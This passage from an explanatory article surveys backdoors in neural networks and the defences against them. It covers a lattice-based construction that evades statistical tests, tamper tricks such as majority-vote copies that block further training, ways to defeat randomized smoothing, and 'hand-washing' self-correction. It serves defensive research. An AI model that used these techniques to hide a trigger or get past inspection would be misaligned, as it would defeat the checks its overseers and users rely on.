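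The developer picks a secret list *z* of *n* entries, each +1 or −1, then draws each row of the table at random, with the constraint that the row's entries, multiplied by the matching entries of *z*, add up to almost zero. With four inputs, *z* could be (1, −1, −1, 1) and a row could be (0.8, 0.3, 0.9, 0.4), since 0.8 − 0.3 − 0.9 + 0.4 = 0. For the input (100, 50, 20, 70), this row gives 141. Adding ten times *z* changes the input to (110, 40, 10, 80), and the row still gives 141. If the same holds for every row, the rest of the network receives the same values for both inputs.

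An honest random table almost certainly has lists like *z* too, but nobody can find them efficiently if the usual lattice problems are hard. The backdoor can therefore be *statistically* undetectable, meaning that even a test with unlimited computing power has only a small advantage. That advantage is at most roughly √(*m*/*n*), and a simple test comes close to it by adding up the squares of the weights, since the total is slightly too low in a backdoored network. For an ImageNet picture with 150,528 values and a first layer with 388 outputs, √(*m*/*n*) is about 0.05. That is too large to count as negligible in cryptography, but a test with so small an advantage gives little evidence about any one network.

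The experiments go beyond what the theorem covers. In one, with tables of 100 inputs and 10 outputs, the planted list left a total of about 1.6 × 10⁻¹⁰, while the best of three search methods reached only 0.03. At this size the theorem covers only planted totals of very roughly 0.01 or more, so a test with unlimited computing power might detect such a strong backdoor. Bogdanov and colleagues think it plausible that efficient tests still could not. In another experiment, on pictures of clothing, the first layer had 784 inputs and 256 outputs, which makes √(*m*/*n*) 0.57 and the statistical guarantee weak.

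A certificate that the output stays the same under small input changes offers no protection here, because the problem is that the output stays the same when it should change. A certificate that different inputs always give clearly different outputs would be false even for honestly built networks of this design.

The harm the backdoor can do depends on the inputs. In the clothing experiment, the altered picture was a boot covered in noise, and treating it as the same boot is hardly a mistake. If the inputs were figures in a company's accounts, the developer could change every figure and a fraud detector would give almost the same score.

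### Taking the random numbers away from the developer

In both the random-features construction and Bogdanov and colleagues' one, the developer cheats only when drawing random numbers. A proof of training that lets the developer choose them would therefore pass a backdoored network. Goldwasser and colleagues suggest that the verifier supply the random numbers, that the developer prove they were drawn properly, or that several parties generate them together. With two parties, joint generation can work like this:

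1. The developer commits to a secret random number.
2. The verifier announces another.
3. The developer reveals the first number, and they add the two.
4. A public generator turns the total into all the random numbers that training needs.

Neither side can control the total as long as the other chooses at random. In these two constructions, training never changes the tampered layer, so the verifier only has to regenerate that layer from the total and compare it with the one in the model. But in most networks training changes every layer, so the verifier would need a proof or a replay of the whole training run.

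The remedy also assumes that both sides have agreed on the training method. A bank that hires a company for its computing power can insist on a standard method. But if the bank hires the company for its expertise, the company chooses the method and may be able to hide a backdoor elsewhere in it. Goldwasser and colleagues leave that case open.

### Further training and smoothing

A customer cannot reliably remove a backdoor by training the network a little more on clean data. In Choudhary and colleagues' results, the trigger's success rate fell to 3.1% in one setting but stayed above 99% in two others. Accuracy on ordinary images recovered quickly in either case, so that recovery does not show that the backdoor is gone.

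A developer can also make a network that further training cannot change. Goldwasser and colleagues put three identical copies of a network side by side and take a majority vote. Slightly changing any single weight can affect at most one copy's answer, so the majority vote stays the same. Every gradient is therefore zero, and gradient descent changes nothing. However, an inspector would easily spot the three copies. Nobody has yet shown that the random-features backdoor can survive further training.

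Randomized smoothing takes a different approach and protects each answer when the network is in use. Goldwasser and colleagues analyse a version for networks that give a score between −1 and 1. It averages the score over noisy copies of the input, with noise of standard deviation σ. Whatever the developer has done to the network, the averaged scores *s* of two inputs *x* and *x*′ satisfy

|*s*(*x*) − *s*(*x*′)| ≤ (3.84/σ) · ‖*x* − *x*′‖.

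With σ = 0.5, an ℓ2 change of 0.1 can move the score by at most 0.77. There is also a proven limit on how much the averaging reduces accuracy, but it is too loose for photographs. If pixel values run from 0 to 1 and correct scores span the full range, the limit on the added error is at least 4σ, which at σ = 0.5 is already the largest error possible. The verifier can measure the averaged network's accuracy instead.

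Smoothing fails against a developer who knows the noise level σ and builds a backdoor that uses larger changes to the input. For example, noise would normally garble a signature planted in the input, but an error-correcting code can recover it if the signature is spread over a large enough change.

It also fails if the developer has corrupted the model's answers for everything near a chosen input. *Oblivious Defense in ML Models* (Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues, 2024) describes a tax authority that buys a fraud detector whose maker has secretly made it approve every return from certain people. Noisy copies of a fraudulent return from one of these people get the same wrong answer as the original, so a certificate for that answer would be valid.

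### Removing a backdoor without finding it

The same 2024 paper proposes a remedy for that case and compares it to washing one's hands, which removes germs whether or not anyone can see them. The idea comes from a 1980s technique for correcting faulty programs. Suppose a program adds numbers modulo 100 but gives wrong answers for a random 15% of inputs. To add 37 and 45 safely, pick a random number, say 81, and use the program three times:

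- 37 + 81 = 18
- 45 − 81 = 64
- 18 + 64 = 82

Each step asks the program a random-looking question, so all three answers are right at least 55% of the time. Repeating this with new random numbers and taking the most common result gives the correct answer almost every time, even if the program always gets 37 + 45 wrong when asked directly.

A similar method works on a neural network if the correct answers are close to a linear function of the input. The correct answer at *x* is then nearly the answer at *x* + *u* minus the answer at *u*, for any *u*. The verifier queries the network at *x* + *u* and *u*, chosen so that each input, taken alone, looks ordinary. A network that is accurate on ordinary inputs will usually answer these queries correctly, and a backdoor aimed at *x* or its neighbourhood has almost no effect. Smoothing lacks this protection because it queries the network only at inputs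 close to *x*. The verifier needs only black-box access, and a test of the network's average accuracy can check every assumption the verifier makes about it.

The method needs an assumption about the task. Goldwasser and colleagues have versions for tasks where the correct answers are close to a linear function, a polynomial, or a member of a family of functions that includes shallow decision trees. They also show that no method can work for every task. Nobody knows of a comparable rule for the right label of a photograph or the right reply to a prompt, so the method doesn't yet apply to image classifiers or language models.

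*Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation* (2024) identifies a more general limit on defending against backdoors that must work for a randomly chosen trigger. For a defender with limited computing power, neutralising such a backdoor is easier than learning the task from scratch, but impossible for any class of functions rich enough to support obfuscation. Large neural networks can imitate any logic circuit, so as a class they are probably rich enough. A defence for them would have to use something more specific, such as the structure of the task or a trustworthy record of how the developer trained the network.
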